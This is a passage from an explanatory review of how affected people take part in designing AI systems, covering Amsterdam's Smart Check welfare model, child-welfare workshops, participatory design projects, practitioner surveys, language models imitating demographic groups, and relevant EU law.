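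The first version of the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. To reduce this bias, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Before the pilot, the city wrote in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than its existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

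The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at identifying applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias test was inconclusive.

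More published detail supports the journalists' version, including the counts the city supplied for each group. But their two articles contradict each other on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot. If caseworkers didn't, any comparison with them depends on applications from an earlier period.

The city may also have been right to call the bias test inconclusive, because whether chance could explain a gap depends on the actual numbers as well as the percentage difference. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, which is about 22 percent more. If the model treated men and women alike, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 15 percent of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 196 women, the percentage difference would be the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that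 large only about 3 percent of the time.

The system probably flagged so many people simply because its cut-off score was too low. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7 percent of people. Raising the cut-off could have reduced the number of flags, but would not necessarily have fixed the bias.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain that the model did not discriminate. The elected city council agreed the following April. The Participation Council had asked for the project to end 20 months before Groot Wassink's decision, but the cancellation is hard to attribute to that request. The developers already knew that bias they couldn't correct would end the project. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had also just recommended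 stopping, and after the pilot Groot Wassink had plenty of reason to agree. Openresearch.amsterdam describes citizen participation as crucial during development, but about the cancellation it says only that the politicians' concerns reflected the Participation Council's.

The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on Smart Check, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Caseworkers went back to choosing whom to investigate, although the city's own test had found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the old system discriminatory too. Cancelling Smart Check did not address the rising cost of living, burdensome paperwork or officials' distrust of recipients, which she and other advocates had wanted the city to focus on. It also did not provide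 the algorithm De Zwart suggested, which would find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

### What parents and caseworkers proposed instead of risk scores

The Participation Council responded to a plan that the city had already made. Stapleton and colleagues began their workshops on predictive tools in child welfare with a more open question, asking what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve. They then asked about the advantages and disadvantages of current tools, and gave participants 20 minutes to think of ideas for changing the tools or child welfare itself. The researchers worked independently of any agency. Two of the seven workshops included only affected parents, so that differences in power would be less likely to influence what people said.

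Most participants opposed the current tools because they thought the tools worsened existing problems in child welfare. But they suggested other ways to use data, with tools to evaluate agencies and their workers, direct resources to families before any maltreatment occurred, and advise teachers and others legally required to report suspected abuse when not to report. They also proposed limits on predictive tools in case agencies kept using them, and alternatives that needed little or no technology.

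Some of these ideas would turn the scrutiny on the agency. For example, an agency could use its records to find offices that often investigate families without good reason, instead of scoring the families. That would change the system's purpose, which adjusting a threshold cannot do.

An earlier team had worked with a child welfare agency and asked workers and community members about scenarios tied to specific design choices. Stapleton and colleagues report that their participants' concerns were consistent with that study's results, but more specific and critical. Their more open questions may partly explain the difference, and so may their choice of participants. They recruited thirteen people through an organisation for affected parents that also trained parent advocates, who may be more critical of agencies than most parents are. The workshops probably didn't turn participants against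 the tools, because surveys before and after showed no significant change in their views.

Children under 18 could not take part, and few former foster children did. This gap is important because a former foster child might weigh wrongful investigations against missed cases quite differently from a parent whom an agency has investigated.

The participants could discuss anything, but they had no power over any tool. No agency had agreed to act on their proposals, and Stapleton and colleagues do not report any agency doing so. Agencies have dropped many privately developed prediction tools, but Stapleton and colleagues attribute this to high error rates and secrecy about how the tools worked. Parents and teachers in St. Paul did stop an algorithm, by organising against it. Allegheny County was still adjusting its screening tool in 2024, two years after the workshop study was published.

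### Wikipedia editors, factory workers and designers

People can more easily refuse part of a design than a whole system, especially when the project depends on their cooperation. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples. It describes five projects in the Scandinavian tradition of participatory design, mostly by researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark.

The first example is Wikinsert, a browser extension for Wikipedia's volunteer editors. Millions of Wikipedia articles have no links from other articles, so readers rarely find them. Wikinsert colours the sentences in an article by their relevance to another topic, which helps an editor decide where to add information or a link. It never edits a page itself. Elmqvist and colleagues write that the tool could have prioritised automation, but that discussion with the community led to a tool that assists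 editors instead.

The evidence for this is thin. Elmqvist and colleagues do not say which editors rejected automation or what an automated version would have done. Wikipedia also had an AI strategy that put human volunteers first, so the researchers might have built the same tool without asking anyone. In a study, five editors combined the tool's suggestions with their own methods and liked spending less time searching. But all five had already helped develop AI for Wikipedia, and they tried only the version that leaves the editing to people.

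The second example is better documented. At LEGO, quality-control workers measure bricks to detect production errors. Researchers visited the workplace and held workshops, where they learned that many mistakes involved nearly symmetrical pieces, which are easy to measure in the wrong place. They demonstrated several ways to guide the workers, including augmented-reality glasses, which add images to what the wearer sees. The workers rejected the glasses and suggested ordinary computer displays instead. After further experiments, the team built a display into a tabletop. When a worker puts down a piece, the system recognises it and shows arrows where the worker should measure.

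The workers also influenced what the AI learned. Because nearly symmetrical pieces caused so many errors, the researchers generated many artificial images of them as training data. But the researchers alone chose the AI methods. The workers' refusal probably redirected the project, since it came during the workshops, but the team might have eventually abandoned the glasses anyway, because a piece proved much harder to recognise when someone held it than when it lay still on the table. Elmqvist and colleagues report no long-term evaluation of the system.

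Participation had much less effect in a project with 30 professionals in graphic design and music production, who took part in interviews and other activities about generative AI. They worried that shared training data and default settings would make everyone's work look or sound alike, and that they would lose credit and income to the companies behind the models. They wanted to decide which parts of their work to delegate to AI.

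Elmqvist and colleagues list this project as having no design outcome. The professionals had detailed knowledge of what makes work good in their fields, but that knowledge never reached the companies that trained the models. In the same project, the researchers also developed a brainstorming prototype with professional designers. Pairs of designers who tried it welcomed its images while quickly generating ideas, but preferred to work without them when making judgements. The researchers could use this finding in their own prototype but not in the commercial products that most designers use.

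In all of these projects, participants had more influence over the problem and the interface than over the model. Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that researchers or companies usually made the core technical choices, such as a model's architecture and training procedure. Some of those choices may not matter to participants, but others do. In the rater experiments, changing the training method affected a model's toxicity more than changing the raters did.

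### Who owns the data and the model

Elmqvist and colleagues also describe an education project that comes closer to shared ownership. High school teachers and researchers developed tools that let students train language models in first-language lessons. In one activity, students read fairy tales by Hans Christian Andersen and label the sentiment of each sentence, which requires them to discuss what the words meant when Andersen wrote them. They then train a model on the labels, test it and revise their work. In another activity, they rate the quality of arguments, which prompts discussion of whose norms a model learns.

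The project then combines labels from different classrooms to train more powerful models, which the contributing classrooms can use. Teachers have begun to upload new datasets and share new ways to use the tools. Students do the same work as paid raters, but they have much more control over the system's behaviour because they can discuss what the labels should mean and then use the resulting model themselves.

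Ownership is still only partial. The researchers' tools rely on existing language models that neither teachers nor students trained. Elmqvist and colleagues note that the teachers share data and practices without a formal governance structure, and they don't describe any formal rules about who owns the combined data or who could withdraw it. If the researchers shut down the tools, the teachers might keep their lesson plans but lose the models. The project also depends on a long partnership with one school, so other schools may find it hard to copy.

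A weather-forecasting company that Elmqvist and colleagues also studied kept ownership for itself. It sells local forecasts to farmers, who decide where to put its weather stations and look after them. Farmers attended workshops on prototypes, and one joined the company's advisory board. The workshops led the company to change its maps, which showed the probability of different weather. The maps looked blurred next to the sharp radar maps farmers were used to, and farmers might have mistaken the blur for poor quality. The company adopted a compromise that looked more familiar but still reflected the model's uncertainty.

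But the company owns the weather stations and the data. Elmqvist and colleagues explain that farmers don't want information about their fields to become public, because it could affect prices and competition. That is a good reason to keep the data private, but the company doesn't have to own it for that. A farmers' cooperative could own the data, keep it private and license it to the company.

Ownership would matter most if the company's interests changed. Farmers want forecasts for 8 to 12 hours ahead, while racing teams, who are also potential customers, want minute-by-minute forecasts for the next three hours. The company has to decide whether to maintain separate models or use a more general one that might suit each group less well. The farmer on the advisory board can argue for farmers' needs, but farmers cannot withhold their past data if the company decides against them.

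Participants can also strongly influence a system's design if they control how people will use its results. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent about 16 months working with a university's emergency planners. Together they chose to simulate the evacuation of a graduation ceremony. The planners' feedback shaped five rounds of design, and the final version used a language model to simulate the movement and communication of 13,000 people.

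The planners had doubted that existing crowd models captured enough detail about their institution, and they had not promised to use the results. Li and colleagues found that the planners engaged seriously only when they could check the parts of the simulation they cared about against reality. Early versions were useful even when they were wrong, because they prompted the planners to explain things they knew but had never written down, such as who would take which role. The simulation eventually influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning.

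The planners could put the simulation's lessons into practice because they were already responsible for those procedures. Parents in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops had no such authority, however good their ideas were. The simulation represented the students and families who attend the ceremony, but they were not design partners, so their views could reach it only through the planners or the language model. A wheelchair user, for example, might have noticed a problem with an evacuation route that the planners overlooked and the model's output did not show.

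### What would have happened otherwise

Cases like these can show how participation works, because readers can follow a specific request from a meeting to a change in the design, as with the request about year of birth in Amsterdam, or see where a request got lost, as with the designers whose views never reached the companies. A single case is also enough to prove that something is possible. The LEGO project shows that workers can turn down a technology that researchers have demonstrated to them, but not how often workers elsewhere would succeed.

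A case cannot directly show what the designers would have done without consulting the people affected. Software makes part of this question easier to answer, because a team can build two versions of a system. Amsterdam's developers, for example, could have trained one model with year of birth and another without it, then compared whom each flagged. That would measure how much the change mattered, but not whether the developers would have made it without the consultation. To judge that, it helps to have plans from before the consultation, a record of what participants requested, and the designers' reasons for accepting or refusing each request.

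Published cases are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose participation changes the design in 30 of 100 projects, and researchers publish 60 percent of those projects but only 10 percent of the rest. They will publish 18 cases in which participation changed the design and 7 in which it didn't. A reader would conclude that participation changes the design in 72 percent of projects, not 30. These numbers are invented, but researchers have reasons to prefer writing about projects that participation changed, particularly if they ran the projects themselves.

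Elmqvist and colleagues say they chose cases that at least one of them knew well and that included some participation, and they acknowledge that their backgrounds bias them in favour of participation. They also included projects with disappointing results, which makes their account more credible. But they left out systems designed without participation, so their cases can't show whether those systems turned out worse.

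Refusals are probably even harder to find in published research, because if affected people stop a system early, there may be no model to test or users to interview. Failures inside government can also stay hidden. The journalists could examine Smart Check because Amsterdam quickly released the system's code and documents, whereas Lighthouse Reports had fought for more than a year to get similar material in other investigations.

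## Surveys and audits: who is involved in practice

A handful of published cases can't show how often designers give people a say, so researchers have audited large sets of projects and surveyed the people who build AI. Audits depend on what researchers wrote about their projects, and surveys on what practitioners remember and choose to report. Both can show who had a chance to influence a system and which parts they could influence, but not whether their involvement changed the finished system.

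### Eighty participatory projects

Delgado and colleagues audited published research using their four modes of participation, which range from consulting people to letting them own the process. They searched a large computing archive and the main AI conferences and found 80 papers that described designing an AI system with participatory methods. The 2023 audit predates most of today's AI products.

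| What the audit counted | Projects out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants could influence the interface | 80 |
| Participants could influence the model, such as its features, objective or thresholds | 8 |
| Researchers involved people in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers worked with the same participants more than once | 18 |
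| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants helped decide early on what their own role would be | 0 |

Influence over an interface, such as a say in how a system explains its outputs, can be valuable, but it mostly benefits direct stakeholders. A clearer screen might help a call screener in Allegheny County, but a family would notice a difference only if it changed the screener's decision. Families have much more at stake in the model and its thresholds, which only 8 projects let participants influence.

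The zero for ruling out AI is partly a result of how the audit selected papers. Delgado and colleagues looked for papers about designing AI systems, and they explain that the teams had defined their work as AI projects from the start. If residents had persuaded a team to spend its money on more caseworkers instead, the team would probably have had no AI system to write about.

*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never develop them, and includes stakeholder feedback among the reasons. Sometimes an organisation asks for the feedback, and sometimes employees, unions or affected communities resist without being asked. People outside the design team therefore sometimes help to stop an AI system, but papers on participatory design are a poor source of examples.

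Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, many of whom had wanted to do more. Academics needed to publish quickly and often had to fit projects into a semester. One team started with the people who were easiest to contact and left out the group it most wanted to help. An industry researcher said participation often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues disagree, because a token exercise can replace a more serious one.

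### What later audits found

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, applied the same four modes to 59 papers published between 2015 and January 2025. These papers used short stories about the future to explore how new technologies might affect people. Researchers consulted participants in 21 of them, included participants in 13, collaborated with them in 17 and let them own the process in 5. The other 3 involved no outside participants.

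This picture is more encouraging, but only 21 of the papers were mainly about AI, and sharing control over a story is much easier than sharing control over a working system. In one project at the "own" level, an indigenous community in Namibia and Angola took group walks and discussed which green energy technologies they would like. They had a great deal of control over the ideas, but this gave them no control over what anyone would build.

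*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. People most often took part in defining the problem, evaluating the system or governing it, and less often in developing or training the model. This seems to conflict with the 2023 audit, in which only a tenth of projects set out to let people shape the system's purpose. The main reason is probably that the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline staff to influence decisions. A project that only tested its interface on users would count in the audit but not in the atlas.

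The atlas is therefore a good place to find examples of influence but can't show how common influence is. Its searches were also mainly in English and German, which may partly explain why so many of its projects are in Europe and North America.

The two audits of AI projects used different methods, but both found that stakeholders take part less often in building the model. At this stage, the team decides what the system should predict and which errors are worse.

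### How people get into a project

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, so it matters how they recruited people. In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined recruitment in 37 AI projects. They chose the projects for variety, so the numbers apply to these 37 and not to the whole field.

Researchers started recruitment in 24 projects and participants in 5. Teams recruited the system's users in 24 projects and people who create or label data in 23, but people subject to the system's decisions in only 14. Teams most often recruited through organisations such as charities, universities and online communities, which they did in 22 projects. They used advertisements, social media and similar channels in 17 projects and personal networks in 10. Some projects used several routes.

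Recruiting through an organisation such as a charity helps because it may already have the trust of people who would ignore an email from a university. But the charity also becomes a gatekeeper, and people who have no contact with any charity are likely to be left out. Readers often can't tell whether this happened, because 20 of the 37 projects did not document how they recruited every group.

Kim and colleagues also interviewed five researchers, all of whom relied heavily on personal networks. One described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a single collaboration. Another regretted leaving out a group of stakeholders, but said including them could have added years to the study because of ethics approval and other hurdles.

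Even when recruitment succeeded, the partners' influence on the algorithm's design did not always last. Three of the five reported that non-profits were no longer using the algorithms built for them. Some researchers had moved to other universities, and some non-profits had changed how they collected data, which made the algorithms obsolete. The partners sometimes benefited in other ways, such as by gaining funding or better data.

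### What companies do

Academic papers reveal little about commercial AI. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Emma Kallina, Thomas Bohné and Jatinder Singh compared official advice with what companies do in practice. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, UNESCO and Amnesty International, to learn why these organisations recommend involving stakeholders.

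The most common reasons for involvement, each given by 26 organisations, were to rebalance power over decisions and to understand the setting in which people would use a system. Twenty-two expected involvement to help developers anticipate risks, 16 expected it to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 wanted it to let outsiders scrutinise systems.

Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who develop AI and interviewed 10 of them. Most questions concerned one specific system that the person had worked on, which should have discouraged answers about what companies ought to do. The reasons these practitioners gave for involving stakeholders were mostly commercial:

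| Reason for involving stakeholders | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|
| To understand stakeholders' needs | 58% |
| To understand their concerns | 52% |
| To make the system easier to use | 48% |
| To fit customers' expectations | 41% |
| To meet legal requirements | 28% |
| To increase public trust | 14% |
| To give agency to the people the system affects | 11% |

In practice, "understanding needs" usually meant the needs of customers and users. End users took part in 58 percent of projects and experts in the system's field in 23 percent. People affected by a system they did not use took part in 11 percent, although 32 percent of practitioners expected their system to affect such people. The general public took part in 4 percent, although 28 percent of practitioners expected their system to affect the public.

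These figures slightly understate the gap, because some of the practitioners who involved a group did not expect to affect it. The next table converts the study's percentages into numbers of people.

| Group | Involved by practitioners who expected an effect on it | Involved by practitioners who did not |
|---|---|---|
| End users | 60 of 97 (62%) | 15 of 33 (45%) |
| Affected non-users | 6 of 42 (14%) | 8 of 88 (9%) |
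| General public | 3 of 37 (8%) | 2 of 93 (2%) |

In the table, 36 of the 42 practitioners who expected their system to affect non-users had not involved any. Some respondents also seem to have been confused by the questions, since 8 reported involving "impacted" non-users of a system they did not expect to affect non-users.

None of the differences between the two columns was statistically significant, but the numbers are too small to rule out a real link. All three groups took part more often when practitioners expected the system to affect them. For non-users, the data are compatible with anything from a fall in involvement of about 7 percentage points to a rise of about 17. The results therefore don't establish Kallina and colleagues' conclusion that whether a system affected a group had no bearing on whether developers involved it. The low level of involvement is a much firmer finding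 than the lack of a link.

### Why involvement comes late

The most common methods for involving people outside the company were prototype testing (42 percent) and usability testing (41 percent). By then a team has usually settled what the system is for, which limits what participants can change. Eight of the 10 interviewees said that most outside involvement came at these later stages, and one explained that it began once there was something to "give away or show".

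None of the 10 described working out a system's objective with its users or the other people it would affect. Nearly all said their own management or a client's management had set it. Three did use outside feedback to check whether an objective was worth pursuing, which could at least lead them to drop it.

Companies have a reason to listen to users, who might otherwise stop buying the product, but less reason to ask questions whose answers could cost them money. Eight interviewees said that what stakeholders wanted might conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it might conflict with what managers or colleagues already believed. One interviewee had felt pressure to "get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that management was mainly worried about bad press.

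Developers, senior executives and legal teams most often decided whom to involve. Only 14 percent of practitioners said that someone responsible for ethics helped decide, and 9 percent named user researchers. Since legal teams have so much influence, regulation might change whom companies involve. In regulated industries, 17 percent of practitioners had involved affected non-users, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. This difference could be due to chance, because it was not significant after Kallina and colleagues corrected for the 15 such comparisons they made.

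The sample has several weaknesses. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and the rest through their own online networks. They had no way to draw a random sample of AI developers. Of those who answered, 82 percent were men, 84 percent lived in Europe and a quarter had worked on AI for less than a year. Junior developers may not know whom another department consulted, which would make involvement look rarer than it is. But the invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who were interested in the subject and whose teams did more of it than most.

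### People who contribute without being asked

The survey asked developers whom they had involved, but many people contribute to AI without developers thinking of them as participants. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers. The paper defines secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. This group only partly overlaps with indirect stakeholders, because someone whose online posts helped train a chatbot may also use it every day.

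Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs, each of which requires the ones below it. People must first be informed, so that they know enough to decide whether to take part. They must then be able to consent or refuse without coercion. Finally, they need agency, the capacity to shape what comes of their participation.

The interviews show how people get stuck at each rung. Katie (all names are pseudonyms) labelled data on Amazon Mechanical Turk. She did not think much about what the data was for until she got a task tagging photographs of border crossings and realised she might be helping with something she disagreed with. She could have refused earlier tasks too, but she had little basis for choosing without knowing their purpose.

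Sabrina, a volunteer moderator, knew that language models learned from the online community she looked after, but she had not consented to this and could refuse only by leaving the community. Fiona had agreed to moderate content for a company that said the work might be "slightly challenging". The work was very different from what she had agreed to, and she ended up watching gruesome videos of the war in her home country.

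Falen's experience was better. She used her clinical knowledge to label mental health data for an AI company, and when a session was too upsetting she could ask for a different one. She had more control over her work than Fiona, though the interview does not show that she could decide what the company's model would do.

That distinction matters for all data contributors. If Sabrina could withdraw her own posts from a training set, she would have agency over her data, but a model trained on billions of other posts would behave much as before. A large group acting together would have more influence. Fiona and Katie both became activists, and Fiona now organises other moderators and campaigns for regulation.

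People may also not need to climb the rungs in order. The parents and teachers who blocked an algorithm in St. Paul gained power over it by organising, not because anyone had asked for their consent. The ladder is more convincing as a list of what developers owe contributors than as a description of how people gain influence.

Twelve interviews can't show how many contributors feel this way. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, whose members probably know more about AI than most contributors do. Most people whose writing was used to train a language model may never have considered the question.

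### People who stand in for others

When the affected people are hard to reach, teams often ask someone else to speak for them. Delgado and colleagues found several kinds of these human proxies. One researcher relied on policymakers to summarise what affected users were saying. Another recruited colleagues who shared a background with the affected group, but admitted that technology company employees might not be typical of it. A team designing a health counselling bot hired actors trained to play patients.

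Specialists in user research can also explain technical choices to participants and participants' concerns to engineers, but relying on them can keep the two groups from talking directly. One researcher said that colleagues had talked to the participants a lot while "I hardly got to talk to them at all". Engineers who get only a summary can't ask participants follow-up questions, and the answers might have led them to change the model.

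A stand-in is sometimes the best available option, but is less likely than an affected person to raise something the team has not thought of. Employees may also hesitate to say that their company should abandon a product.

Software can also act as a proxy, as when models of participants voted on food donations in Pittsburgh. But a model records someone's views at only one moment. A researcher on a similar project told Delgado and colleagues that people's priorities changed while they were answering the questions. Someone might at first care only about resources close to home, then start to consider poverty in other areas.

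### Language models that imitate groups

A trained model of this kind at least starts from a real person's answers. Some researchers now skip collecting real answers and tell a language model to answer as a member of a particular group. This is cheap and fast, and most tempting for the groups hardest to recruit.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested how well language models can stand in for people from different demographic groups. It used 43,402 judgements by 971 people, who had rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were on five-point scales. The researchers had 23 openly available models rate the same texts, first with no instructions about identity and then as a person of a given gender, age, race or level of education, or a combination of two of these.

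A score from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match, measured how closely the full spread of a model's predicted ratings matched the spread of the real group's ratings. The full spread matters because a group that mostly gives middling ratings can have the same average as one that splits between the extremes.

With no instructions about identity, the models matched White and college-educated people best. When told whom to imitate, models trained only to predict text moved closer to every racial, gender and educational group they imitated. Models also trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, moved closer to men and White people on average but further from women, Asian people and especially Black people.

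The problem was worst for ratings of offensiveness. When instruction-trained models imitated Black raters, their match with real Black raters fell by 0.074. That is like moving the predicted ratings about 0.3 of a step further from the real ones on a five-point scale. The match fell most for Black women, by 0.087, the largest drop in the study.

The next table shows what went wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, it compares how far each group's average offensiveness rating was from the overall average with how far the instruction-trained models shifted when they imitated that group.

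| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift when models imitated the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models overestimated how offensive women would find them. Black raters found the comments somewhat more offensive than average, and the models exaggerated the difference by about half. A company that used such a model to check a product might believe it had taken women's views into account when it had relied on a stereotype of them.

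Imitating these groups did not worsen the models' match with them on politeness, but this seems to have been mostly luck. The models initially rated emails as less polite than people did, and taking on almost any identity raised their ratings. Imitating Asian raters also raised them, even though that group had rated the emails as less polite than average.

Larger models were better at matching people overall but no better at using the instruction about identity. The largest had 70 billion parameters, and the study did not include the leading commercial models, which might do better. It also covered only three tasks in English, with an average of about six ratings per text. But the errors were largest for some of the groups that developers most often fail to recruit, so a team can't assume that a model imitating these groups will make up for their absence.

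### What European law requires

Developers who rarely choose to involve affected people might involve them more often if the law required it. Two especially relevant European Union laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act, adopted in 2024.

The GDPR comes closer to requiring consultation. Under Article 35, an organisation must assess the impact on people before it processes their personal data in a way that is likely to put their rights at high risk. During the assessment, it must seek the views of those people or their representatives "where appropriate", as long as this doesn't compromise commercial or public interests or security. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, it should record its reasons if it doesn't seek these views or decides against them. Training a model on personal data counts as processing,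 so the consultation can happen early enough to affect the design.

The AI Act's main duties to affected people concern information. Article 26 requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system at work. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make or help make decisions about people must also tell those people that a system is being used.

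Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers to assess how a high-risk system might affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must identify the groups it is likely to affect and the specific risks to them, then notify a regulator of the results. The article does not require them to consult those groups, though an introductory passage says they "could involve" representatives of affected people, independent experts and civil society organisations. A city using a welfare model like Amsterdam's would probably have to list applicants as an affected group, but it could do so without consulting any of them.

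| Provision | What it requires | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Seek the views of people whose data is involved, where appropriate | Consult, with wide exceptions |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work | Inform |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them | Inform |
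| AI Act, Article 27 | Assess risks to affected groups and notify a regulator | Neither inform nor consult those groups |
| AI Act, Article 95 | Encourage voluntary codes of conduct, which may promote stakeholder participation in design | No duty on developers to involve anyone |

The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the start date for the duties in Articles 26 and 27. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. The Act also makes the impact assessment come late by assigning it to the organisation that uses the system. A city that buys a finished model can decline to use it or change how staff respond to its scores, but may be unable to change what the model predicts.

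None of these provisions gives affected people a share in the decision, but national law sometimes does. In Germany, an employer needs its works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. This makes the works council an active stakeholder in any AI system the rule covers, but it represents only the employer's own staff. Customers, welfare applicants and other people outside the company have no comparable right under either EU law.
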